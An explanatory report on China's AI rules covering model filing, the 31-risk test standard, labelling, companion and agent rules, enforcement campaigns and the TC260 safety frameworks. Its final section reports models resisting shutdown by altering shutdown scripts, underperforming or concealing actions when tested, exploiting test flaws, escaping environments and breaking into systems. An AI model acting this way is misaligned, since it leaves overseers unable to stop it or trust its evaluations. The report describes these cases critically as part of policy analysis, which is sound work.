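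The duty to file on the algorithm track extends beyond the company whose name is on the app. As the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview of China's AI rules, explain, the deep synthesis rules also require filings from firms that supply the underlying technology. Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, lists four main documents:

- a signed letter of commitment
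- an account of how the firm organises responsibility for the security of its algorithms
- a self-assessment report on the algorithm's security
- a text for publication

The company submits everything online. According to Pi and colleagues, it must also provide its business licence, the identity papers of its legal representative and of the person responsible for the algorithm, and details of the product, such as the number of monthly users and the protections for young people. The CAC has seven templates for the self-assessment. Five are for older kinds of algorithm, such as search, ranking and delivery scheduling. The other two are for generative AI, one for companies that serve the public directly and one for those that supply business clients. Both focus on national security, misinformation and harmful output.

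On the large-model track, the company applies to the provincial office of the CAC, which passes the file up to the national CAC. The company also submits its user agreement, its rules for labelling data, its list of blocked keywords and the questions it used to test the model. Officials then consult with the company, often in several rounds, and test the model. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for this mixture of online filing and offline negotiation. The most demanding part of the system therefore rests on administrative practice, which the CAC can easily tighten or relax and which companies would find hard to challenge.

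An app that only calls a model someone else has already filed can take a shorter route. Its operator registers with the local CAC office, a procedure called *dengji* instead of *beian*, and regulators generally don't conduct a substantive review of the app first. Most of the scrutiny therefore falls on the companies that build models, and thousands of smaller firms can build products on those models with less paperwork.

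The public sees very little of what companies submit. The CAC publishes the name and category of each algorithm, the company, the product, its main purpose and the filing number, but not the self-assessments or test results. It releases the entries in batches as Word documents, with no searchable website.

A service without a number cannot lawfully launch. If it launches anyway, officials can order it offline. Pi and colleagues also list fines and, in extreme cases, criminal liability for the people responsible. Companies may first encounter the requirement at an app store, since some stores now ask for an algorithm filing number before they list a new app. This private enforcement began before the Measures took effect. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, an early analysis of the filing duty by the lawyers 解 and 赵 (2023), reports that a leading app store operator announced on July 31, 2023, that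 it was removing nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services. The operator told developers that their apps lacked the permits China requires and referred them to the deep synthesis rules.

### The Chinese and British registers compared

In a study presented at FAccT 2026, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing, Pi and colleagues compared the Chinese register with Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which government bodies publish records of the algorithms they use. They read both countries' laws, official explanations and filing templates, and compared the two systems on five points: their aims, their legal basis, who must register, what they must submit, and what becomes public. They also collected and counted the published entries.

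By November 2025 the Chinese register held 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organisations. Generative AI services made up 67.3% of the entries, and technical support for generative AI another 20%. About three-quarters of the organisations had registered only one algorithm. Tencent had the most, with 33, followed by ByteDance with 23 and Baidu with 19. DeepSeek, whose model became famous worldwide in January 2025, had only two, the first published in June 2024.

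The British register had about 80 records by 2025, and each contains far more information. Departments describe how a tool works, what data it uses and what risks they have found, and anyone can search the records online. But no regulator checks them, and a department can use a tool it has not registered. According to its record, a police tool that grades the risk of domestic abuse was to have an impact assessment before deployment. Three years after the record was published, the assessment had not appeared. The police had put the tool on hold, but this was known only from other sources.

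Pi and colleagues conclude from this contrast that the Chinese register works as approval before market entry, while the British one resembles voluntary disclosure, even though British departments must take part. Some of the difference arises because China's register covers companies that want to sell something, which a government can block, while Britain's covers the government's own departments.

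The study is based on published documents, so it describes how the Chinese system should work. Pi and colleagues could not observe how officials check filings, and they doubt the authorities can fully verify such detailed submissions. If reviewers mostly accept companies' own test results without checking them, the approval system would be a much weaker control than its formal powers suggest.

Local governments also have reasons to want companies to pass. Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen offers up to RMB 1 million (about US$140,000) for each registered algorithm. That is ten times the largest fine in the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. They conclude that the register serves industrial policy as well as control, since the subsidies reward compliance and attract AI firms to the city.

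By October 31, 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing with the national Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and 955 apps and functions built on filed models had completed local registration. These are the latest official figures, published on November 20 in the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). They are much lower than the study's 5,822 entries because they exclude the algorithm track. They also count services, so they are only a rough guide to the number of separate models.

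Filings are accelerating. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed filing, including 446 that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Another 497 followed in the first ten months of 2026, and the number of registered apps more than doubled. These totals show that the review has not kept the market small, but they don't show how strict it is, because the CAC's notice gives no figure for companies that failed or gave up.

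### Thirty-one risks and how to test for them

Article 17 does not specify what a security assessment should contain. TC260, the standards committee that works under the CAC, set out the requirements in a technical document, TC260-003, on February 29, 2024. The full text is in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard with most of the same figures, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation of it. The standard is only recommended, but Pi and colleagues describe it as the benchmark for large-model filing in practice.

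Both documents list the same 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of core socialist values, nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as infringing copyright or leaking trade secrets, and seven are harms to other people's rights, such as defamation or invasion of privacy. The last two concern inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine and finance.

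| What the company prepares or checks | Figure in the 2025 standard |
|---|---|
| Keyword list | At least 10,000 terms, with 200 for each values risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination |
| Test questions for output | At least 2,000, with 50 for each values or discrimination risk and 20 for each other risk |
| Acceptable output | At least 90%, in 1,000 answers checked by people and 1,000 checked by software |
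| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500; the model refuses at least 95% of a sample of 300 |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500; the model refuses no more than 5% of a sample of 300 |
| Acceptable training data | At least 96% of 4,000 items checked by people, and 98% of a tenth of all data checked by software |

The 90% pass rate is in the main text of the 2025 standard, but the list sizes and refusal rates are in an annex "for reference". In the 2024 document, the list sizes were recommendations, and a company that fell short of them could still report that it fully met the requirements.

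Whether a model passes depends partly on questions its developer wrote. The 90% pass rate also applies to the whole sample rather than to each risk. If a company's bank of 2,000 questions contains the minimum of 50 on separatism, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them, and a model that got all 25 wrong could still score 97.5%. Officials who test the model themselves would presumably notice such failures. The pass rate is stricter in one respect, because it applies to the model's answers before any filter removes unacceptable ones.

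The first refusal test checks that a model declines certain questions, and the second checks that it answers others. A developer could make a model politically safe by training it to decline anything that mentions China's government, but that model would fail the second test, which includes questions about China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". The model therefore has to give acceptable answers on these subjects and refuse only questions that are obviously extreme or that try to draw out illegal content. The company decides which questions go in each test's bank, so a model can meet the standard and still give the kind of refusals on Tiananmen and Xinjiang that outside testers have found.

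The number of political risks among the 31 depends on how broadly "political" is defined. The first group, headed socialist values, contains eight risks. Three are plainly political: subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism. The other five are terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity, false and harmful information, and anything else the law prohibits, and the last two could easily include political speech. The eight also get the most attention per risk, with at least 200 keywords each. But most of the 31 risks are not about politics, and a Western regulator might test for many of the same things, including discrimination, privacy and copyright.

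None of the 31 risks is a dangerous capability. The list has some bearing on misuse, since a chatbot that gave bomb-making instructions might fail for endangering people's health or promoting terrorism. But the test checks a sample of answers for forbidden content. It does not measure how much a model could help a determined user make a pathogen or break into a network, whether it would deceive its operators, or whether it could copy itself to another computer. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that China's current measures are aimed mainly at content and security harms, not at preventing catastrophe.

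The 2024 document did mention such capabilities. Under a general clause, providers were to pay attention to long-term risks, be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and focus on the possible use of generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The clause set no test or threshold, and the main text of the 2025 standard no longer contains it. The subject may have been left out because TC260 had published its first Safety Framework in the meantime.

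The 2025 standard is stricter in other ways. Developers must regularly check their models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves. Models that run on a phone or other device need a built-in filter, a regularly updated keyword list and a log of safety events. However, the standard is looser about repeat violations by users. The 2024 document required providers to act, for example by suspending service, when a user entered illegal or unhealthy content three times in a row or five times in a day. The new standard lets each company set its own limit, as long as it tells users the limit.

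### From finished model to public launch

Suppose a company in Guangzhou has just trained a chat model and wants to offer it to the public in a phone app. It would go through roughly these steps. The thresholds come from the 2025 standard.

1. The company works out which procedures apply. It trained the model itself and the app is for the public, so it needs both a large-model filing and an algorithm filing. If the app had only called another firm's filed model, local registration could have replaced the large-model filing.

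2. It gathers its records on the training data. It should have sampled every source before and after collecting from it, and rejected any in which more than 5% of the content was illegal or "unhealthy". Staff now check 4,000 items by hand, of which at least 3,840 must be acceptable, and software checks a tenth of the whole collection. A company that kept no such records during training would have a serious problem at this point, because it cannot easily remove a bad source from a finished model.

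3. It compiles a list of 10,000 keywords and writes at least 3,000 test questions. Two thousand test the model's output against all 31 risks, 500 are questions the model should refuse, and 500 are questions it should answer.

4. It tests the model. People check the answers to 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and at least 900 must contain none of the 31 risks. Software checks another sample of 1,000 against the same pass mark. The model must refuse at least 285 of 300 questions from the refusal bank and no more than 15 of 300 from the other. If it falls short, the company retrains it and tests again.

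5. It writes the assessment report, itself or through an outside firm. The 2024 document asks for a result on every provision: "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable". It also asks for the signatures of the legal representative, the head of the safety assessment and the person responsible for its legal side. A failed provision does not end the process. The company can show that another measure is just as effective, or explain how it will meet the requirement later.

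6. It sends the report to the Guangdong office of the CAC with the user agreement, labelling rules, keyword list and test questions. Officials there put questions to the company and test the model, and the company may have to make changes. The provincial office then passes the file to the national CAC, which issues the filing number.

7. It submits the four algorithm documents through the CAC's online system. The 2022 rules would let it do this up to ten working days after launch, but an app store may refuse to list the app without an algorithm number, so it makes sense to file earlier.

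8. It launches the app. The model's name and filing number must appear in a prominent place or on the product page. The app needs labels on AI-made images and video, a complaints channel, and a way for users to keep their conversations out of future training, no more than four clicks from the main screen.

After the launch, the company updates its keyword list at least once a week and its test questions at least once a month. It employs people to monitor the output, in numbers that suit the size of the service, and reassesses the model after every important update. If the details in its filing change, it has ten working days to tell the regulator.

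## Which rules came after 2023, and how are they enforced?

A company that launched a chatbot in China in 2023 has since taken on several new duties. It has had to label the model's output since September 2025. Since April 2026 it may need an ethics committee to approve its research projects, and since July 2026 it has faced extra rules if the chatbot acts as a friend or lover. The Cybersecurity Law gained a clause on AI in January 2026, and that May three agencies published guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks for users instead of only answering questions. Officials can enforce only some of these documents, and they have mostly acted against missing labels, fake or vulgar content, and apps that never filed.

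### Labels on AI-made content

According to *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, the deep synthesis rules of 2023 already required a visible label where content might confuse the public, and a hidden technical mark. The labelling measures of March 2025, in force since September 1, 2025, set out the details. In AGORA's translation, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), a visible label can be text, a symbol or a sound, such as a spoken notice at the start of an audio clip. The hidden label goes into the file's metadata and contains the provider's name or code and a reference number, so that officials can trace the file to the service that made it.

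Platforms have to check what their users upload. If the metadata identifies a video as AI-made, the platform must tell viewers so. If the metadata contains no label but the user says the video is AI-made, the notice says that it may be. If there is neither a label nor a declaration, but the platform detects signs of AI generation, the notice says that the video is suspected to be AI-made.

A provider may supply a file without a visible label if the user asks for one. The provider must first make clear in the service agreement that the user is responsible for labelling, and must keep logs for at least six months. No one may maliciously remove, alter or forge a label, or supply tools for doing so. Someone who runs an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) on a home computer has no provider to add labels, so labelling depends on the user's honesty and the platform's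 ability to detect AI content.

The mandatory standard GB 45438-2025 took effect on the same day and specifies the labelling method. A commentary in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* describes the two documents as a move from broad to more precise regulation. The measures contain no penalties of their own. Under Article 13, the internet, telecoms, police and broadcasting authorities handle violations using existing laws and rules. But app stores must check an AI app's labelling materials before listing it, and companies must include such materials in their algorithm filings. A company that ignores the rules may therefore also lose market access.

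Large developers complied quickly. According to Caixin Global (2025), companies including DeepSeek, Zhipu and SenseTime had introduced watermarks, disclaimers or detection tools by September 3. Zhipu's chatbot displayed an "AI-generated" notice and added a disclaimer to any text that users copied.

### The Cybersecurity Law and ethics reviews

The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law, Article 20, imposes no obligations on developers. It is in the chapter on "Support and Promotion of Cybersecurity", which describes what the state will do. AI Safety in China describes the clause as part of a strategy of adding AI provisions to existing statutes instead of passing a separate AI law.

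The industry ministry (MIIT) and nine other bodies issued the ethics review measures on a trial basis. The measures impose duties and apply to research as well as products. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's guide to the rules on human-like AI, gives April 2, 2026, as the date they were published and took effect. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives March 20, perhaps the date of signing.

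Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees that review AI projects before work proceeds, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. They may hire an outside service centre to do the review. Certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts, and the same centre cannot do both reviews. The draft required a committee only "where conditions permit", but the final text dropped that phrase.

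Unlike the Interim Measures, these reviews could in principle cover a powerful model that a laboratory keeps for its own staff. Their effect will depend on what the committees look for. Latham & Watkins describes the high-risk category as including activities that affect human behaviour, emotions or health, which are quite different concerns from cyberattacks or escape from human control. The committees also work for the institutions whose projects they judge. Two institutes, CAICT and CESI, plan to write standards for risk assessment and reviewers' skills, so much of the practical detail is not yet settled. Neither the newsletter nor the law firm mentions a fine for skipping a review.

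### Rules for AI companions

The rules on AI companions contain more specific duties and penalties. The CAC and four other agencies, including the police ministry and the market regulator, issued them on April 10, 2026, and they took effect on July 15. They cover services for the public that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of talking to provide continuing emotional interaction.

The final text, as given in a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), bars providers from aiming to replace users' social lives or control their minds. It also bars them from flattering users into emotional dependence or manipulating them into unreasonable decisions. Providers must make clear that the user is talking to an AI, give a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, and end the conversation when the user asks, without the character trying to prolong it. The text also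 repeats the usual bans on political content and adds one on "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of history that undermine its own.

A provider must assess the safety of its service and send a report to the provincial CAC office when it launches the service or changes it significantly. The same applies when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The report includes training data, protection of minors and how the provider handles users in crisis.

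The table compares the final text with the CAC's draft of December 27, 2025.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | April 2026 final text |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Any that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally | Only those with continuing emotional interaction; customer service, office, teaching and research tools are exempt if they involve none |
| User threatens suicide | A human takes over the conversation, and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider offers help or takes other necessary steps, and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
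| Minors | Guardian's consent for emotional companionship | No virtual partners or relatives for any minor; guardian's consent for other companion services if the child is under 14 |
| Older users | No imitation of their relatives or other people close to them | Guidance and risk warnings |
| Training on conversations | Separate consent for any conversation data | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
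| Major safety risk | Provider restricts or suspends service to the user, keeps records and reports to the authorities | Provider restricts or suspends the service and keeps records |
| Fines where other laws set no penalty | None | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 if the violation harms someone's life or health |

The newsletter AI Safety in China concluded that the final version was softer overall but gave children stronger protection. It had expected the CAC to drop requirements that companies could hardly meet at scale. Human takeover is one example, since a popular app would need trained staff on duty day and night. The newsletter counts parental consent for children under 14 among the stronger protections, but the draft had required a guardian's consent for every minor. Under the final version, a 15-year-old may use a companion app without a parent's permission, provided the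 character does not play a partner or relative.

Not all the changes favoured companies, since the final rules added fines that were not in the draft. The highest fine is about US$30,000, compared with US$1 million per violation under California's SB 53. Losing access to the market would cost a large company far more. Officials can suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a fault, and app stores must reject or remove companion apps that break the rules on assessment and filing.

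The CAC also removed the draft's duty to report serious dangers to the authorities. A practice guide that TC260 published in September 2025 tells AI service providers to notify regulators of significant incidents, but it is only guidance and carries no fine. The CAC also cut a promise in Article 3 to "prevent abuse and loss of control". The drafters probably meant companion services getting out of hand, not an AI escaping its operators, and no other clause relied on the phrase.

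Dong and Wang (2026), in the Chinese law journal article *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, find the rules' definitions vague and the division of responsibility between direct and indirect providers unclear. They also criticise the test for vulnerable users as crude and recommend considering users' mental condition. Under the present rules, a depressed adult gets the general crisis protections but not the special ones for children and older people.

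### What the agent guidelines oblige anyone to do

On May 8, 2026, the CAC, the planning agency (NDRC) and MIIT published "Implementation Opinions" on AI agents. The document says future rules should prevent agents from using human-like techniques to spread harmful values. In the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, this passage is in a paragraph on speeding up research into policies, regulations and ethical standards. Some accounts make the Opinions sound like a set of prohibitions. For example, China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, which summarises a report by Caixin, lists agents as "barred" from using these techniques to spread harmful values.

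Unlike the companion measures, the guidelines have no penalty clause or effective date. They also do not require companies to submit anything. Point 11, which covers agents in sensitive sectors and key industries, comes closest to a binding rule. Under it, the CAC and the relevant regulators are to decide where such agents may operate and apply "filing requirements, testing, and product recalls", in accordance with laws, regulations and security standards. Officials can therefore use powers they already hold, but a regulator would need authority from another law to recall a faulty medical agent. For low-risk uses such as office work and entertainment, the guidelines rely on companies' self-assessment, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

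Much of the rest of the guidelines describes future work. Point 3 supports writing mandatory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, media and public security, which would bind companies once issued. Point 4 suggests exploring a registration platform that would give agents digital identities. Point 6 distinguishes between decisions that only the user may take, those that need the user's authorisation, and those that an agent may take alone, and says that users should keep the final say. This could become an important rule about human control, but the guidelines don't specify which decisions belong in each group.

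Point 8 of the guidelines lists "loss of operational control" as a risk, along with data poisoning (corrupting a model's training data) and privacy leaks. A CAC official also told the press that "loss of behavioral control" is a danger of agents with high autonomy and broad permissions. But 19 of the 38 points describe uses the government wants to encourage, from factory scheduling to court work. The guidelines support the State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025, which aims for agents and similar applications to reach over 70% adoption by 2027. The lawyer Wang Xinrui, quoted by China Policy, thinks the guidelines are aimed mainly at governments, public institutions, state-owned enterprises and large platforms, and says they give these bodies rules for pilots, testing, rollout and building infrastructure.

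AI Safety in China describes a 90-page TC260 report that identifies 11 threats from agents and proposes eight new standards, six of them planned for the next year or two. The report deals mostly with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but also covers limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene. On July 1, TC260 issued security guidelines for organisations that deploy or use agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines*. As of early December 2026, an agent offered to the Chinese public must meet the existing rules on filing, labels and data, but no binding rule specifically limits what it may do on its own.

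### Who has been punished, and for what

The best-known labelling case involved ByteDance. On April 28, 2026, the CAC announced that inspections had found three of the company's products failing to label AI content effectively. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) identifies them as Jianying (the Chinese version of the video editor CapCut), Maoxiang (an app for creating and talking to AI characters) and Jimeng AI (a content generator). Officials summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalised the individuals responsible. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) mentions no fine or product suspension.

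Ordinary account holders faced harsher penalties, though with less publicity. The authorities removed more than 98,000 social media accounts for posting AI-made videos and other content without proper labels, according to OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents.

The CAC enforces rules mainly through campaigns, which concentrate on a published list of problems for a few months. Campaigns against the misuse of AI began in April 2025 and April 2026. Xinhua published the CAC's statements on the two phases of the 2026 campaign in *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) and *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026).

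| | Phase one, reported July 6 | Phase two, reported September 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Models without filing or registration, weak content filters, data poisoning, missing labels | False information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors |
| AI products, sites and apps acted against | More than 14,000 | More than 2,400 |
| Items removed | More than 6 million | More than 5.61 million |
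| Accounts acted against | More than 26,000 | More than 49,000 |
| Also withdrawn | Over 1,300 AI goods on sale and 9 open-source datasets | None listed |

Phase one came closer to regulating models, because it covered missing filings, filters and poisoned data. The CAC also praised companies for particular safeguards. For example, it credited the developer MiniMax with detecting and blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software with AI, and DeepSeek with screening its training data for malicious samples. The CAC therefore notices cyber misuse, but its statement reports no penalty against a developer for failing to prevent it.

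The second statement gives examples of what officials punished. Some accounts had used AI to rewrite classic novels such as *Journey to the West* with lurid plots, which the CAC calls "digital swill". Others had faked scenes of disasters, put celebrities' faces on vulgar dances, or shown children in violent or sexualised situations. The only products cited were platforms whose AI characters produced pornographic or otherwise harmful material, and the CAC partly masked the platforms' names. It said that operators who refused to correct these problems faced warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure, but it did not say how large the fines were or break down the 2,400 cases by penalty.

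Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) reports 14 police cases of false claims about companies, several of which involved AI. In one, a man in Henan province made a fake video of a car crash and posted it on Douyin. Most of the people involved received administrative penalties, and one faced criminal charges.

On September 15 the CAC published another batch of cases. Most concerned ordinary cybersecurity and privacy, including one in which a Chongqing property company was fined for secretly identifying customers by their faces. HexCode (2026), in *Key Takeaways from the CAC’s Latest Enforcement Cases*, highlights two others, one about AI labels and one about an intermediary service for access to large models. These two show officials acting against businesses as well as account holders.

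None of these announcements names a leading developer's model that officials refused, suspended or fined, for a dangerous ability or any other reason. Some models may still have failed, since the CAC does not publish refusals. It tests models and negotiates changes before launch, so it may settle the most serious problems in private. Reviewers may also not look for dangerous abilities at all, which would fit the content of the 31-risk test.

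In April 2026 China's foreign investment review office blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, which makes general-purpose agents, and ordered the parties to unwind the deal, according to China Policy. This was the most forceful action against an AI company in this period, and its purpose was to protect a strategic industry rather than to regulate how a model behaved. It shows that Chinese authorities can block an AI company's plans when they consider the stakes high enough.

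### One technology at a time

Wang calls writing narrow rules of this sort "small-incision" legislation. He thinks it suits products that change quickly, because a short rule can address the typical risks now and broader laws can consolidate the common issues later. 段 and colleagues report that the CAC has also published draft rules on digital humans (computer-generated characters that look and speak like people), and that MIIT has issued a plan for standards on humanoid robots.

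The main advantage of China's narrow rules is speed. The companion rules took effect 200 days after the CAC published its draft, while the EU's first high-risk duties will apply three and a half years after it adopted the AI Act. This comparison somewhat overstates China's advantage, since the EU was regulating many industries at once and the CAC only one type of app. But a regulator with a narrow rule can also correct mistakes sooner. The labelling measures, for instance, gave platforms a procedure for unlabelled uploads less than three years after the deep synthesis rules introduced the two types of label.

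The rules are also cumulative. Latham & Watkins points out that a companion service must still comply with the earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI. One app may therefore need an algorithm filing, a model filing or local registration, labels on its output, a companion safety assessment and perhaps an ethics review. Large companies can handle this paperwork more easily than small ones. AI Safety in China reported on an article in *Science* in which Chinese legal scholars and employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek called for simpler and better coordinated rules.

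Gaps are harder to fix because officials usually write a rule only after a product has become popular. Zhao explains in *China's new AI rules* that the earlier regulations offered only limited guidance on agents and companions. Open-source agents spread rapidly in China from late 2025, and security researchers found that these agents could leak company data or follow malicious instructions hidden in what they read. Regulators responded within months, but they issued only guidelines.

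Separate rules for each type of product are poorly suited to regulating dangerous abilities. A model that can help someone make a pathogen can do so whether a company sells it as a chatbot, a companion or an agent. A regulator would have to put the same safety test into every product rule, or write a rule about models themselves. The labelling and companion measures contain no such test, and the agent guidelines only propose studying how to test agents' security.

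## What do the safety frameworks of 2024, 2025 and 2026 say about losing control of AI?

The Safety Framework covers several dangers that China's product rules leave out, including loss of control. TC260, the standards committee, has published a new version every September since 2024. Version 1.0 listed loss of control last among 26 risks and treated it as a future risk. Version 3.0 described models that had already refused to shut down or hidden their abilities from testers. But the Framework is not binding, and these warnings appear alongside a statement that innovation comes first.

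### Three versions in three years

TC260 wrote the first version to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic proposal from 2023. That version classifies the risks of AI, proposes technical remedies, and lists measures for governments and industry. It ends with advice for developers, service providers, users in key sectors and the general public. The later versions keep this structure.

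CNCERT, the national computer emergency centre, released version 2.0 jointly with TC260. Sheehan and Singer note in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) that version 2.0's acknowledgements include research laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. TC260 worked on version 3.0, published on September 14, 2026, with the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology centre, among others, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The warnings about loss of control therefore come from bodies close to the regulator.

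Version 1.0 divides its 26 risks equally between two classes. Inherent risks come from flaws in models, data or computing systems, and application risks come from how people use AI. Version 2.0 adds derivative risks, which are wider effects on society such as lost jobs. Version 3.0 keeps all three classes and gives agents and robots their own headings. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), explains that an agent's online actions can now directly affect the physical world.

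| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes of risk | Inherent, application | Derivative risks added | The same three, with separate headings for agents, robots and cyberattacks |
| Loss of control | Future AI might gather resources, copy itself and seek power | This might follow a sudden leap in intelligence | AI already shows self-accelerating improvement, and some models have resisted shutdown |
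| Place in the text | Last item under ethical risks | Also one of the governing principles | Preface, governing principles, model risks and derivative risks |
| Remedies | Emergency controls in key sectors | Circuit breakers, final decisions by humans | Monitoring, early warning, emergency response, a management framework for agents |
| Grading of risks | Proposed, without a method | Three factors | The same three factors |

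### From a future danger to a reported one

Version 1.0 covers loss of control in a single sentence, in which TC260 warned that AI might acquire outside resources, replicate itself, become self-aware and end up "attempting to seize control from humans". The official English text uses the phrase "there is a risk", but the Chinese is more tentative, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times that translates it as a possibility that could not be ruled out.

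TC260 placed the sentence under ethical risks, after discrimination and changing attitudes to work and having children. It proposed two remedies for these risks, and they offered weak protection against an AI seeking power. One was to filter training data and check outputs for discrimination. The other was to equip AI in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive areas with efficient emergency controls. These might help if a deployed system failed but would do little about a model that escaped from a laboratory. TC260 also advised users in key sectors to keep AI under human authorisation and be ready to return quickly to manual methods after an accident.

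Version 2.0 described a scenario for losing control in which AI undergoes a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, then gathers resources, copies itself and seeks power. Regulators can learn from the mistakes of weaker systems if abilities grow gradually, but a sudden leap might give them no such warning, so precautions would have to be in place beforehand.

The same version added a governing principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". Commentators close to the government treated this as a major change. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called it a "major leap" in the logic of governance, China Daily reported. In a commentary on the CAC's website, Wang described the Framework's aims as protecting national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote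 that the new version had brought existential risks into policy. Sheehan and Singer, who quote Hong, warn that such expert commentaries are an imperfect guide to what regulators will do.

Version 2.0 also proposed more specific remedies. An appendix on trustworthy AI called for human control at critical stages, so that people make the final decision. For extreme situations, TC260 suggested "circuit breakers" and "one-click control", which would halt a system at once. Both rely on someone noticing the problem in time and on the system not interfering with the switch.

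A year later, the committee reported cases in which models had interfered with it. A box in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) summarises three kinds of behaviour from industry reports:

- Some models, told to shut down, kept working by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some models that recognised a test performed worse on purpose or concealed what they had done, in order to get a more favourable result.
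- Some models exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, broke out of it and entered real systems outside.

TC260 does not identify the models. The third kind of behaviour resembles an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that had escaped their controls broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The Straits Times mentions this case and one from August, when Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Chinese regulators therefore cannot treat this as a problem only with American models.

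The box appears under model safety, a category of inherent risks that also includes familiar faults such as false answers. In it, TC260 warns that models pursuing a goal may take permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive their evaluators or refuse users' instructions. TC260 no longer makes these dangers depend on AI becoming self-aware. For example, a model might disable a shutdown script simply because stopping would prevent it from finishing its task.

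TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes systems harder to interrupt and safety tests less reliable. Unreliable tests are a serious problem for China's filing system, which relies on testing before launch. A model that recognised the tests could pass them and then behave differently in public use. Adding similar test questions would not solve that problem.

The preface to version 3.0 goes further, describing AI as already showing a self-accelerating trend in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. Recursive improvement means AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build its successor. TC260 asks whether the speed and direction of this process could exceed what people can foresee and control, and calls for vigilance. In the newspaper column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) cites the passage while arguing that China and the United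 States should slow down and let their companies share safety information directly.

Another new warning is that an agent with a legitimate task might break into a system, without being told to, because that helps it finish. A serious attack of this kind could cause widespread damage without warning. According to a second box, advanced models have repeatedly carried out multi-step cyberattacks in simulations and broken out of test environments.

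In the governing principles of version 1.0, TC260 promised timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. Version 3.0 adds human survival and development to that list. It also calls for research into shared international norms on catastrophic AI risks, and for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response that keep AI under human control at all times. Xi Jinping had used almost the same words about human control in July.

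### Grading an agent that orders medicines

Version 1.0 called for AI systems to be graded by risk but gave no method. Version 2.0 introduced three factors for grading them: how intelligent a system is, what it does, and how widely people use it. Version 3.0 keeps these factors, and its first appendix covers the principles of grading. The second appendix, a framework for managing the risks of agents, is three times as long as the first.

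The main text of version 3.0 divides the risks of agents into four groups:

- **Identity and permissions.** An agent may have more access than it needs, or an attacker may steal its credentials.
- **Reasoning and planning.** It may misunderstand its instructions, or someone may redirect it towards another goal.
- **Use of tools.** It may rely on software or data that an attacker has altered.
- **Memory.** It may store something false, or leak what it has stored.

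A separate draft standard covers AI applications. According to China Briefing, assessors grade each risk by how likely the harm is and how severe it would be, using five levels: low, general, relatively serious, major and extraordinarily major. The draft lists risks in five areas, including information and the physical world, and the highest applicable level becomes the overall grade.

Suppose a chain of 200 hospitals wants an agent to order its medicines. The agent reads prescriptions and stock records, decides what is needed and places orders without asking a pharmacist. The steps below combine the factors and agent risks in version 3.0 with the levels in the draft standard. The levels are only illustrative.

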